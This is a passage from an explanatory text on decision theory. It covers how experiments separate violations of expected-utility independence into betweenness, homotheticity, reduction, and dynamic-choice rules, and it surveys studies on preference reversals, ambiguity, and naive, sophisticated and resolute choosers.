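- The weighted-utility agent has V = (0.6p₂ + p₃) / (2p₁ + p₂ + p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of the worst, middle and best outcomes. This is the same as (0.6x + 0.4y) / (2 − x).

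All three satisfy ordering, continuity and dominance. For each agent, we find the gamble on the best prize that the agent considers exactly as good as getting the middle prize for sure. We then mix this gamble and the sure prize half-and-half to test betweenness, and divide the chance of winning in each of the two original options by four to test homotheticity.

| | Mixing-averse | Mixing-seeking | Weighted-utility |
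|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best prize that ties with the sure middle prize | 70.7% | 25% | 75% |
| Score of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score of their even mixture | 0.427 | 0.572 | 0.6 |
| 25% chance of the middle prize | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.086 |
| Gamble with its chance divided by four | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.103 |
| Condition violated | Betweenness | Betweenness | Homotheticity |

Dividing the chances by four divides the mixing-averse agent's scores by 16 and the mixing-seeking agent's by 2. This never changes a ranking, so neither agent can show a common-ratio effect. The weighted-utility agent does show one. If we make its 75% gamble very slightly worse, it prefers a guaranteed middle prize, but it switches to the gamble when we divide the chances by four. Mixing lotteries that it considers equally good makes no difference to it.

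In Dekel's version of the weighted-utility agent's formula, the middle prize has utility 0.6 + 0.2v. Its utility is therefore 0.75 on the indifference line through the sure middle prize and about 0.63 on the line through a 25% chance of it. The slope of the indifference lines in the triangle rises from 1.5 at the worst outcome to 4 at the best.

Mark Machina proposed that people's indifference curves become steeper in this way, or "fan out", throughout the triangle. Green and Jullien prove that an agent in their family, which includes the rank-dependent agents, can satisfy a general version of his hypothesis only if it maximizes expected utility. So if people's curves do fan out everywhere, rank-dependent utility does not correctly describe their choices.

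The first two agents, mixing-averse and mixing-seeking, both fit the rank-dependent formula with u₂ = ½, using the weights g(p) = p² and g(p) = √p respectively. The mixing-averse agent also fits the quadratic formula. It values a lottery as if it had to draw twice and keep the worse result, since x² is the chance that both draws give at least the middle prize and y² is the chance that both give the best. The mixing-averse agent satisfies mixture symmetry, but the mixing-seeking agent does not. When the sure prize and the gamble are mixed in the proportions 25:75 or 75:25, the mixing-averse agent values both mixtures at 0.445, while the mixing-seeking agent values them at 0.547 and 0.576 respectively.

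### Three diagnoses of the same choices

Payró's *Mixture-betweenness* attributes Allais-type violations to indifference lines that aren't parallel, not to their being straight. The disappointment-averse agent fits this diagnosis, because it satisfies betweenness and violates homotheticity. But the mixing-averse agent makes the same choices, and it satisfies homotheticity and violates betweenness. If its worst, middle and best prizes are nothing, a million and 5 million, it chooses L1 (scored 0.5) over L2 (0.495), and L4 (0.010) over L3 (0.006).

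Regret theory provides a third diagnosis. Suppose an agent values having a million instead of nothing at 11, having 5 million instead of a million at 1, and having 5 million instead of nothing at 13. An expected-utility maximizer with the first two values would value the third at their sum, 12, so this agent feels some extra regret about large differences.

In the first pair, L1 does better on one ticket, by 11, and L2 does better on ten tickets, by 1 each. The agent chooses L1. What it does next depends on how the experimenter draws the tickets:

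- If one ticket settles both L3 and L4, the agent again gains 11 on one ticket and loses 1 on each of ten. It chooses L3, so there is no Allais pattern.
- If each lottery has its own draw, there are 10,000 equally likely pairs of tickets. L4 pays 5 million against L3's million in 110 pairs and against nothing in 890, while L3 pays a million against nothing in 990. L4's total advantage is 110 × 1 + 890 × 13 − 990 × 11 = 790, so the agent chooses L4.

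When the same ticket decides both lotteries, this agent ignores any ticket that pays the same in both, as it should according to the usual argument for independence. But its preferences are intransitive. It prefers the separately drawn version of L4 to L3, and L3 to the version of L4 decided by the same ticket as L3, but it is indifferent between the two versions of L4. Both versions have the same chance of paying 5 million, so the cases in which only one wins balance out.

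An experimenter who records only "L1, then L4" could therefore attribute the choices to a violation of homotheticity, betweenness or transitivity. Asking the agent to compare a mixture with its two parts would identify a mixing-averse agent, and repeating the second question with shared tickets would identify a regretful one.

### What three outcomes cannot show

If every lottery has its own draw, and all the questions use the same three prizes, even an unlimited number of questions won't reveal the regretful agent's intransitivity. Fishburn shows that when the agent ranks three outcomes without a cycle, skew-symmetric utility produces the same choices among their mixtures as weighted utility. The regretful agent would choose exactly like a weighted-utility agent with

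V = (11p₂ + 13p₃) / (p₁ + (12/13)p₂ + p₃).

Within this triangle, its preferences are transitive but violate homotheticity. The cycle of pay raises needed four outcomes, which were raises of 0%, 6%, 8% and 10%.

Rank-dependent utility has a similar limit. With three outcomes, two lotteries that share a tail must have the same x or the same y. If they have the same y, the one with the higher x dominates the other, and it still dominates if we change y in both lotteries. The same argument applies if they share x. Choices among lotteries on three outcomes can therefore refute ordinal independence only if they also violate dominance.

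Chew and Epstein observe that the rank-dependent formula also requires all indifference curves in the triangle to have the same slope where they meet the edge on which the middle outcome has zero probability. But a violation of this prediction wouldn't refute ordinal independence, because Green and Jullien's more general formula satisfies the axiom without requiring equal slopes. Their formula lets the weight on a probability depend on the size of the prize, so the failure might lie in the rank-dependent assumption that one weighting function applies to every prize.

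We need at least four outcomes to test ordinal independence separately from dominance. In the earlier example with prizes of $0, $10, $20 and $30, neither lottery dominates the other, before or after we replace the shared chance of $30 with $20. An agent whose preference changes after the replacement violates ordinal independence but not dominance.

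## Splitting independence into reduction and compound independence

Most tests of independence rely on reduction, the assumption that only a lottery's final probabilities matter. Segal's *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990) separated this assumption from the rest of the independence axiom. The rest is compound independence, which means that if we replace one branch of a multi-stage lottery with one the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new lottery.

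Together, the two conditions imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. By compound independence, it prefers a two-stage lottery that leads to A with probability α and to C otherwise over the same lottery with B in place of A. By reduction, it is indifferent between these two-stage lotteries and the mixtures αA + (1−α)C and αB + (1−α)C, respectively. The agent must therefore prefer the first mixture to the second, as independence requires. If its preferences also satisfy ordering and continuity, it maximizes expected utility.

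On its own, neither condition restricts choices between one-stage lotteries much. We can extend any ranking of one-stage lotteries to two-stage lotteries by multiplying out the probabilities, which satisfies reduction. Or we can replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent (the sure sum that the agent considers equally good) and rank the resulting one-stage lottery. This satisfies compound independence as long as the original ranking respects dominance. So if an agent's one-stage choices violate independence, it violates at least one of the two conditions, but we can't tell which from those choices.

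Von Neumann and Morgenstern suspected that reduction was the critical axiom. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) quotes them suggesting that a theory would have to abandon the axiom to allow for people who enjoy or dislike gambling itself.

### An agent that breaks only reduction

Take a disappointment-averse agent of the kind Gul described, with β = 1 and utility equal to the number of dollars. It values a chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, at px/(2 − p) dollars. It evaluates a two-stage lottery by replacing the second stage with its certainty equivalent.

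| Lottery | Value |
|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,667 |
| 25% chance of $3,000, in one stage | $429 |
| 20% chance of $4,000, in one stage | $444 |
| 25% chance of going on to a sure $3,000 | $429 |
| 25% chance of going on to an 80% chance of $4,000 | $381 |

The agent takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. An observer would normally call this pattern, the common-ratio effect, a violation of independence. When the second pair comes in two stages, though, the agent sticks with the $3,000, as compound independence requires. It violates reduction, because it values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $444 in one stage and $381 in two.

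Another agent could have the same one-stage preferences and respect reduction. It would value both versions of the 20% chance at $444, so it would prefer going on to the gamble, even though it prefers the sure $3,000 to the gamble itself. This violates compound independence. We can only distinguish the two agents by asking about lotteries with more than one stage.

Segal thought people resemble the first agent more than the second. Kahneman and Tversky had found some support for this in what they called the isolation effect. When people have to commit in advance to a choice they will face only if they get past a first stage, most choose as they would if there were no first stage.

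### Preference reversals

In preference reversals, researchers blamed transitivity for behaviour that violations of independence or reduction could also produce. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes one of their pairs of bets:

- the likely bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
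- the long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Participants chose the bet they would rather play and separately put a price on each bet. In 32% of responses in the experiment with real payoffs, they chose the likely bet but put a higher price on the long shot. They did the opposite in only 5%. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran new experiments "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics", but found the same effect.

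We can infer intransitive preferences from these answers only if the prices are people's true certainty equivalents. Most experimenters used a procedure in which the participant names the lowest price they would accept for a bet, then gets a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, they receive that amount. Otherwise they play the bet. Suppose a bet is worth $3 to you. Asking for $4 instead of $3 matters only if the offer falls between the two, and then you have to play the bet when you would rather have taken the money.

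This argument for honesty ignores all offers where both prices give the same result, and only independence justifies ignoring them. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the procedure reveals true certainty equivalents if and only if the participant maximizes expected utility. Their example is an agent with rank-dependent preferences, which are transitive. The likely bet is worth $3.065 to this agent and the long shot $3.038, so it chooses the likely bet. But it does best by stating prices of $3.43 for the likely bet and $4.33 for the long shot.

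Segal showed in 1988 that a violation of reduction could have the same effect. His agent sees the pricing procedure as a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines whether it keeps the bet, and the second determines how much it receives if it sells. Raising its stated price changes both the chance of selling and the range of offers it might receive, so compound independence doesn't guarantee that stating the true price is best. The likely bet is worth $3.86 to the agent and the long shot $3.85, but the agent states prices of $3.82 and $3.85, which reverses their order.

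Braga finds this example unconvincing, and it is certainly fragile, because the two bets differ in value by a cent and the result depends on how the agent divides the procedure into stages. If the agent treated each possible offer as a separate branch, compound independence alone would make honest reporting optimal.

Charles Holt had already given another explanation in 1986, based on experimenters' usual practice of picking one task at random and paying only for that one. Suppose a participant has three tasks, a choice and two pricings, each with a one-third chance of counting. Choosing the likely bet then means preferring a one-third chance of playing it to a one-third chance of playing the long shot, with the same pricing tasks making up the other two-thirds in both cases. If the participant reduces the whole experiment to one lottery, we need independence to conclude that they prefer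 the likely bet itself.

Holt's explanation doesn't always predict the common kind of reversal. According to Braga, if Karni and Safra's agent treated all three tasks as a single lottery, it would show the rare kind, choosing the long shot but pricing the likely bet higher ($4.00 versus $3.24).

### Dividing the reversals among their causes

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated intransitive choices from misleading prices by adding a sure sum of money, X. They looked at people who chose the likely bet over the long shot but priced the long shot above X and the likely bet below it. These people also chose between each bet and X, which left four possibilities:

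| Long shot or X? | Likely bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| X | X | Price of the long shot too high | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Likely bet | Price of the likely bet too low | 6.1% |
| X | Likely bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Only the choices in the top row form a cycle. In the other rows the choices are transitive, but at least one price contradicts them.

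The payment scheme used the prices only to rank the bets. Participants played either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, so Karni and Safra's objection doesn't apply. A participant who likes mixtures and treats the experiment as one lottery might still give inconsistent answers on purpose, to get an even chance of playing each bet. But both kinds of reversal produce that same mixture, so a taste for mixtures can't explain why one kind is so much more common. Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals without the Independence Axiom*, also found reversals in a design that doesn't rely on independence.

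Tversky and colleagues concluded that most reversals occur because people evaluate bets differently when they choose than when they set prices. When setting prices, people give too much weight to the amount they could win. The expected-utility axioms describe a single ranking, so if people use different rankings for the two tasks, we can learn little about which axiom either ranking violates by comparing a choice with a price.

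Response times fit this explanation. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people take longer over choices that their prices later contradict. They attribute this to a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing. Braga adds that regret theory can't account for all the reversals. It implies that anyone who prefers the likely bet to the long shot should also prefer a sure $4, the most that the likely bet can pay, to the long shot, but many people price the long shot well above $4.

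Some people do seem to have intransitive preferences, though. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, removed the prices altogether and asked 200 people to make only choices. One set of three options was

- a 30% chance of £18
- a 60% chance of £8
- £4 for sure.

Regret theory allows someone to choose the £8 gamble over the £18 gamble, the sure £4 over the £8 gamble, and the £18 gamble over the sure £4, but it doesn't allow the reverse cycle. Each participant faced five sets of three options. Of the 1,000 resulting sets of choices, 169 formed the allowed cycle and 35 formed the reverse. Ninety-eight participants cycled only in the allowed direction and 19 only in the other.

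Holt's argument can't explain this difference. Anyone who completes a cycle in either direction has picked each of the three options once. If they treat the experiment as a single lottery, both cycles give them the same chances, so they have no reason to favour one. The result is therefore good evidence against transitivity, provided random mistakes don't produce one cycle more often than the other. It doesn't conflict with Tversky and colleagues' finding that few preference reversals come from intransitive choices.

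### How random payment can hide a violation

Holt's objection applies to any experiment that pays for one randomly chosen answer, including the asset experiment by Dembo and colleagues and the Zurich experiment. Harrison and Swarthout observed in 2014 that virtually every experiment on departures from expected utility relies on independence in this way.

The disappointment-averse agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose it respects reduction, faces both common-ratio questions, and knows that a coin flip will decide which one counts. It has four possible pairs of answers:

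| First answer | Second answer | Overall chance of $3,000 | Overall chance of $4,000 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 25% chance of $3,000 | 62.5% | 0% | $1,364 |
| $3,000 for sure | 20% chance of $4,000 | 50% | 10% | $1,357 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 12.5% | 40% | $1,339 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | 0% | 50% | $1,333 |

If the agent faced each question alone, it would give the answers in the second row, which no expected-utility function fits. With random payment, its best choice is the $3,000 option both times, so its violation no longer appears in the data.

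The same thing happens to every agent that satisfies betweenness and reduces the whole experiment to one lottery. Let v be the value of the agent's best set of answers. In Dekel's formula, a lottery is worth more than v exactly when its expected utility, calculated with the utility function for v, is above v. If changing one answer raised that expected utility, the new set of answers would be worth more than v, contradicting the definition of v. Each answer therefore maximizes expected utility with the same utility function. Apart from ties, no list of questions paid for in this way can show that the agent violates independence.

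Random payment works for agents that satisfy compound independence and treat each question as a separate branch of the experiment. Choosing the option they prefer in a branch improves the whole lottery, so they answer honestly. But if such an agent's preferences violate independence, they must also violate reduction. An experimenter who uses random payment and accepts the resulting violations of independence as genuine therefore assumes that participants do not reduce the experiment to a single lottery.

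The alternative is to ask each person only one question and pay for it. This avoids the problem, but no single choice between two of Allais's lotteries can violate independence, so the experimenter has to compare different people's answers and assume that their preferences are alike. Harrison and colleagues warn that people differ so much that reliable comparisons would need far larger samples than most experiments have.

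### Testing reduction directly

Harrison and colleagues compared both payment methods in an experiment on reduction. Their two-stage lotteries used "double or nothing" coin flips. In one, a coin flip gives either $20 or $10, and anyone who gets $10 must flip again for $20 or nothing. The one-stage equivalent is a 75% chance of $20.

The experiment had 40 pairs of lotteries. People in one group each chose from a single pair and received whatever their chosen lottery paid. Another group of 62 people chose from all 40 pairs, and a roll of the dice decided which choice was paid.

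Ten pairs offered a choice between a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent. People who respect reduction should be indifferent, so their choices should split about evenly. Among the 32 people who answered one of these as their only question, the choices didn't differ significantly from an even split. In the 40-question group, the share choosing the two-stage lottery varied far more between pairs than chance would explain (p < 0.0001).

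Another 15 comparisons tested whether replacing a two-stage lottery with its one-stage equivalent changes whether people choose it over a third lottery. The single-question group showed no significant difference overall. In the 40-question group, people switched significantly more often in one direction than the other in four of the 15 comparisons, mostly rejecting the one-stage version but accepting the two-stage version.

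Harrison and colleagues conclude that random payment can distort tests of basic axioms. Their results are consistent with that, but the test of indifference had only 32 answers from the single-question group, spread over ten pairs, compared with 620 from the other group. A sample that small would reveal only very large violations. Answering 40 questions may also have changed how people chose, regardless of the payment method.

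*Deconstructing the Allais Paradox* (Shechter, 2020) tested reduction and independence separately using Allais's problem. Violations of reduction were a significantly bigger problem than violations of independence, both when people chose between lotteries and when they priced them.

Other tests of reduction come from research on ambiguity, meaning risk with unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red and half black than on an urn with an unknown mix, whichever colour they bet on. One explanation is that they treat the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, which first determines the mix and then the ball.

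The disappointment-averse agent that violates reduction would do this. Suppose drawing a red ball pays $100 and the unknown urn is equally likely to be 25% or 75% red. The agent values the bet at $14.29 if the urn is 25% red and at $60 if it is 75% red. It treats the bet on the unknown urn as an even chance of those two sums, which it values at $29.52. It values the same bet on the half-and-half urn at $33.33. An agent that respects reduction would value both bets equally, because both give a 50% overall chance of drawing a red ball.

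Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, compared people's attitudes to ambiguous bets and to two-stage lotteries with known probabilities. People who reduced the two-stage lotteries correctly were almost always neutral about ambiguity, and most people who were neutral also reduced correctly. Halevy suggested that a failure to reduce underlies Ellsberg's pattern.

Later studies also found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries go together, but not always so closely. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found that most people who were neutral about ambiguity did not reduce two-stage lotteries, and that almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral about ambiguity. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most participants, including a group of policy makers, reduced two-stage lotteries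 when the probabilities were known and simple enough. Some apparent violations of reduction may therefore come from difficult arithmetic.

Random payment can distort these experiments too. Suppose one question offers a bet on red from the unknown urn, another offers a bet on black from the same urn, and a coin flip decides which question counts. Someone who takes the unknown urn both times has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. An ambiguity-averse person who treats the two questions as one decision could therefore look ambiguity-neutral. *Randomize at your own Risk* tests for this in an experiment with more than 400 people. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants seem to have combined their choices into a single decision, while the other half treated each question separately.

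## Splitting independence into rules for choice over time

In a multi-stage lottery, an agent may have to make a choice partway through, after chance has settled some of the risks. Economists draw such problems as decision trees, which branch wherever the agent chooses or chance decides. Three rules for choosing in these trees together imply independence:

- Separability: a choice depends only on what can still happen from that point.
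- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it preferred at the start.
- Reduction for plans: a plan is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, however the tree is drawn.

An agent that violates independence must therefore break at least one of these rules. To find out which, we have to watch it choose at different points in a decision tree.

### How the rules imply independence

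The common-ratio choice can come in four versions:

| Version | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| Immediate choice | $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Delayed choice | A draw with a 75% chance of ending in nothing, then the immediate choice if the agent survives |
| Advance choice | The same draw, but the agent must commit to one of the options beforehand |
| One-stage choice | A 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000 |

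Suppose an agent takes the $3,000 in the immediate choice.

1. An agent that survives the draw in the delayed choice has exactly the same possibilities ahead of it as in the immediate choice. By separability, it takes the $3,000 there too.
2. By dynamic consistency, taking the $3,000 after the draw was the plan it preferred before the draw. If it has to commit in advance, it therefore commits to the $3,000.
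3. That plan gives a 25% chance of $3,000, and the other plan gives a 20% chance of $4,000. By reduction, the agent prefers the 25% chance of $3,000 in the one-stage choice.

The common-ratio effect is therefore impossible. The same argument holds for any lotteries A and B in place of the two options, any C in place of getting nothing, and any probability α of surviving the draw. An agent that chooses A over B must prefer αA + (1−α)C to αB + (1−α)C, which is the independence axiom.

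The same reasoning rules out Allais's choices, however the agent ranks P (a million for sure) against Q (a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million). Each of his two questions can be drawn as a tree with an 11% chance of reaching a choice between P and Q. The trees differ only in what the agent gets the other 89% of the time, which is a million in one tree and nothing in the other. By separability, the agent picks the same option in both trees, so it ends up with L1 and L3 or with L2 and L4.

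This derivation is usually credited to the economist Peter Hammond, whose *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) splits the premises slightly differently. His consistency premise is separability. His other main premise, which he calls consequentialism, is that trees offering the same final possibilities must lead to the same results, whatever their shape. This premise covers steps 2 and 3 together, since the delayed, advance and one-stage choices all offer the same two lotteries. The term can be confusing, because *On The Independence Axiom* and many other works use "consequentialism" for separability.

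Hammond's premises also imply transitivity. Suppose an agent always takes A over B, B over C and C over A. Offered all three at once, it must find at least one acceptable, say A. Now suppose it can either take B or go on to a choice between A and C. The same three outcomes are available, so A must still be acceptable, and the agent must be willing to take A over C at the second choice. By separability, it must also be willing to take A over C when no choice came before, which contradicts the assumption that it always takes C. Similar trees rule out B and C. An agent that breaks the rules for decision trees may therefore have cyclic preferences without violating independence.

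Completeness requires a weaker assumption. Grilo (2026), in an online summary with the same title as Hammond's paper, traces it to the assumption that the agent always finds at least one option acceptable. But finding an option acceptable doesn't show that the agent can compare its options, just as making a forced choice doesn't.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Before the draw in the delayed choice, an agent that shows the common-ratio effect and respects reduction prefers the plan of taking the gamble, but if it survives the draw, it will prefer the $3,000. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) introduces the possible responses to this conflict with an older example of Hammond's. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would least like to become an addict, but once they have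 started they won't want to stop.

- A naive chooser picks whatever plan looks best at each point, without noticing that its preferences will change. It starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. It never starts.
- A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, even when it would now prefer something else. It takes the drug and stops.

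The naive chooser violates dynamic consistency, and the resolute chooser violates separability, because it takes a gamble after the draw that it would refuse if there had been no draw. Machina argued in 1989 that people who violate independence would choose in this way, valuing each option as part of the lottery that the whole tree offered. (Whether it is rational to do so is a separate question.)

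The sophisticated chooser is harder to classify because definitions of dynamic consistency differ. Hey and Lotito count it as dynamically consistent, since it never adopts a plan it will abandon. But it violates dynamic consistency as defined above, because it doesn't carry out the plan it would most have liked to follow. Under Hey and Lotito's definition, it instead breaks the rule that the shape of the decision tree doesn't matter, because it gets a different result when it can commit in advance.

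### Questions that tell them apart

The disappointment-averse agent from the previous section values a 25% chance of $3,000 at $429 and a 20% chance of $4,000 at $444. In the delayed choice, the naive and sophisticated versions of this agent behave the same way, because both take the $3,000 if they survive the draw. We can separate them by adding an exit before the draw, as Hey and Lotito do in one of their trees. The agent then chooses between going on to the draw and accepting a 25% chance of $3,050, which it values at $436.

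The naive chooser compares $436 with the $444 it expects from gambling, so it goes on. If it survives, it takes the $3,000 instead of gambling. Overall, it had a 25% chance of $3,000 when it could have had the same chance of $3,050. The sophisticated chooser foresees this, compares $436 with $429, and takes the way out. The resolute chooser goes on and gambles.

The table adds the agent that violates only reduction, which values each later stage by its certainty equivalent:

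| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute | Violates only reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Delayed choice | $3,000 | $3,000 | Gamble | $3,000 |
| Advance choice | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | $3,000 |
| One-stage choice | 20% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |
| Delayed choice with a way out | Goes on, then takes $3,000 | Takes the way out | Goes on, then gambles | Takes the way out |

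No two columns are the same, so an observer who asks all five questions can identify the agent if the agent makes no mistakes. The last question isn't enough by itself, because a cautious expected-utility maximizer would also take the way out, and a bolder one would go on and gamble. Only the naive chooser's behaviour is incompatible with expected utility in that tree alone.

The amount an agent would pay also helps distinguish the sophisticated chooser from the other two. Before the draw in the delayed choice, the naive and resolute choosers would both pay up to $444 to play, while the sophisticated chooser would pay only up to $429. The sophisticated chooser would therefore pay up to about $16 for a chance to bind itself to the gamble. The other two would pay nothing for this, since the resolute chooser will stick to its plan anyway and the naive chooser wrongly expects to.

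Hey and Lotito explain why experimenters can't simply ask people what they plan to do. If the answer isn't binding, people have no reason to answer honestly, and the question may make them plan when they otherwise wouldn't have. Making the answer binding turns the delayed choice into an advance choice.

### Testing the rules one at a time

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used four principles of dynamic choice to separate the possible explanations of the effect. They gave different groups of people different decision trees, so they could pay real money without presupposing any of the principles. People's choices violated timing independence, the principle that it shouldn't matter whether someone chooses before or after the draw. The derivation above uses dynamic consistency for this step, from the delayed choice to the advance choice. Most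 theories of dynamic choice include timing independence, even those that give up the independence axiom.

Separability held up better than the other principles in that experiment, and two later experiments had similar results. This surprised some economists, since Machina's defence of theories without independence depends on people violating separability. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, therefore designed an experiment to make violations of separability as likely as possible. Each of 377 participants faced a single paid task, built around a choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group just made the choice. The others first had to get through a draw with a 25% chance of success, by picking squares on a screen. Some picked one square out of eight, six of which were losing squares. Others had to pick six of eight squares in a row without hitting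 the only losing one.

| Before the choice | People who started | People who got to choose | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draw | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One risky pick | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six risky picks | 167 | 46 | 52% |

If people were resolute, the survivors should have gambled more often than the group with no draw. Psychological research on mood suggests instead that people who have just been lucky will be less willing to gamble. The differences were small and not statistically significant. When the researchers asked 144 people to explain their choices, only 4 mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

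The participants had reason to violate separability, because they weren't expected-utility maximizers. When they answered hypothetical common-ratio questions, the share choosing the riskier option rose from 54% to 88% in one pair and from 53% to 88% in the other. If everyone had kept the same preferences in the paid task and been resolute, the survivors' share should have been about 35 percentage points higher than the other group's. It was 6 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23 points lower to 11 points higher. If the hypothetical answers are a fair guide to these people's preferences, the experiment rules out a mostly resolute population, though a few participants may have been resolute.

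Field evidence on separability is less clear. Contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal* take different risks depending on how lucky they have been. But Cubitt and colleagues point out that lucky and unlucky contestants are left with different prizes and get different offers, so we never see the same choice after different histories.

Hey and Paradiso tested timing independence with prices instead of choices in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (1999). They asked 40 students in York to bid for the right to play delayed, advance and one-stage versions of the same problem. In one of the three sets, the available lotteries were a 30% chance of £4 and a 24% chance of £12. The average bids were £4.51 for the delayed version, £2.42 for the advance version and £3.92 for the one-stage version. In all three sets, the students bid significantly less for the advance version than for the other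 two.

None of the three types would do this. Naive and resolute choosers value the delayed and advance versions equally. A sophisticated chooser never values the delayed version more, because in the advance version it can commit to the choice it would have made in the delayed one. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may be unsure of their future preferences or may prefer to put off decisions. However, the bids are doubtful measures of how much students valued each version, and some students may have misunderstood the auction. The better of the two lotteries in that set pays £2.88 on average, well below what students bid for the delayed version. In another set, they bid an average of £7.77 when the best available lottery paid £2.40 on average.

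Comparing groups can also hide people whose violations cancel out. Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same people several versions of each problem to test dynamic consistency, separability and reduction person by person. More than a quarter of their participants satisfied independence but violated two of the three rules. For example, someone might take the $3,000 in the immediate choice, gamble if they survive the draw in the delayed choice, but commit to the $3,000 in the advance choice and prefer a 25% chance of it in the one-stage choice. Their immediate and one-stage choices fit expected utility, so an observer who saw only those two would miss the violations of separability and dynamic consistency.

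Nebout and Dubois also found that violations of reduction depended heavily on the size of the probabilities, so which rule fails in a common-ratio experiment may depend on the probabilities the experimenter picks.

### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito tried to work out which type each person was. They gave 50 students in York three sets of four trees. In one set, the students could accept a 25% chance of £31 (and otherwise £1) or go on to a draw with a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. The students had 15 minutes with each set, during which they could practise as much as they liked. They then made choices in all 12 trees and bid for each tree in an auction. The researchers fixed the supposedly random draws so that everyone would reach the later choices, and they admit in a footnote that this was deception. In the 2010 experiment, the draws really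 were random, and they eliminated 233 people before they could choose anything.

People give different answers to the same question about 25–35% of the time, so Hey and Lotito didn't rely on any single choice. They assumed each student had rank-dependent preferences, worked out what a naive, sophisticated or resolute student would choose and bid, and picked the type that fitted best.

*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) used a different task with 71 participants in Rome. In each of 27 problems, participants divided €40 between Left and Right, and the computer picked a side at random. They then divided the money on that side between two further options, and the computer picked again. The researchers added a fourth type, the myopic chooser, who makes the first decision as if there won't be a second.

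| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito: all 50 participants | 25 | 5 | 20 | Not tested |
| Hey and Lotito: 28 clearly not expected-utility maximizers | 15 | 1 | 12 | Not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione: all 71 participants | 9 | 16 | 39 | 7 |
| Hey and Panaccione: 35 clearly not expected-utility maximizers | 2 | 7 | 24 | 2 |

The rows for clear violators matter most, since the types don't differ for an expected-utility maximizer. Among clear violators, 54% were naive and 43% resolute in the first sample, compared with 6% and 69% in the second. Both studies found more resolute people than the researchers had expected. Few people in either study fit economists' usual assumption that people with changing preferences are sophisticated.

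Many individual labels are uncertain. In one example from Hey and Lotito, a student had a 63% probability of being naive and a 31% probability of being sophisticated. In the Rome experiment, one type fitted significantly better than all the others for only 36 of the 71 participants. Hey and Panaccione also simulated participants whose types they knew. Their method nearly always labelled the naive, sophisticated and resolute ones correctly, but it mislabelled 30% of the myopic ones, 12% of them as resolute.

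Whether someone seems to violate independence can also depend on the type we assume. For one participant in Rome, the resolute formula fitted best by a wide margin and implied that the person distorted probabilities. The myopic formula, fitted to the same decisions, implied no distortion, which would make this person an expected-utility maximizer who didn't look ahead.

### Why the experiments disagree

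The experiments by Cubitt and colleagues suggest that dynamic consistency fails, while the Rome experiment suggests that separability does. Hey and Lotito's results are split between the two. The conflict is real, because the 2010 experiment should have detected large numbers of resolute people. If 43% to 69% of the people responsible for the common-ratio effect had been resolute, the survivors' rate of gambling would have been roughly 15 to 24 percentage points higher, which is outside the confidence interval.

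One explanation is that people become resolute when they have time to plan. Hey and Lotito's students spent 45 minutes with the trees and practised playing them. In Rome, participants had to wait 45 seconds before confirming each first decision, and they faced the same kind of problem 27 times. In the 2010 experiment, participants saw only one tree, once. Hey and Lotito suggest this explanation for the many resolute students in their sample, but it doesn't explain why half of their students were naive after so much preparation.

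Cubitt and colleagues compared the choices of randomly assigned groups, so they didn't need to assume a formula for anyone's preferences. The other two studies assumed rank-dependent utility. Someone who had different preferences or used a rule of thumb would still have received the closest label, even if it fitted poorly.

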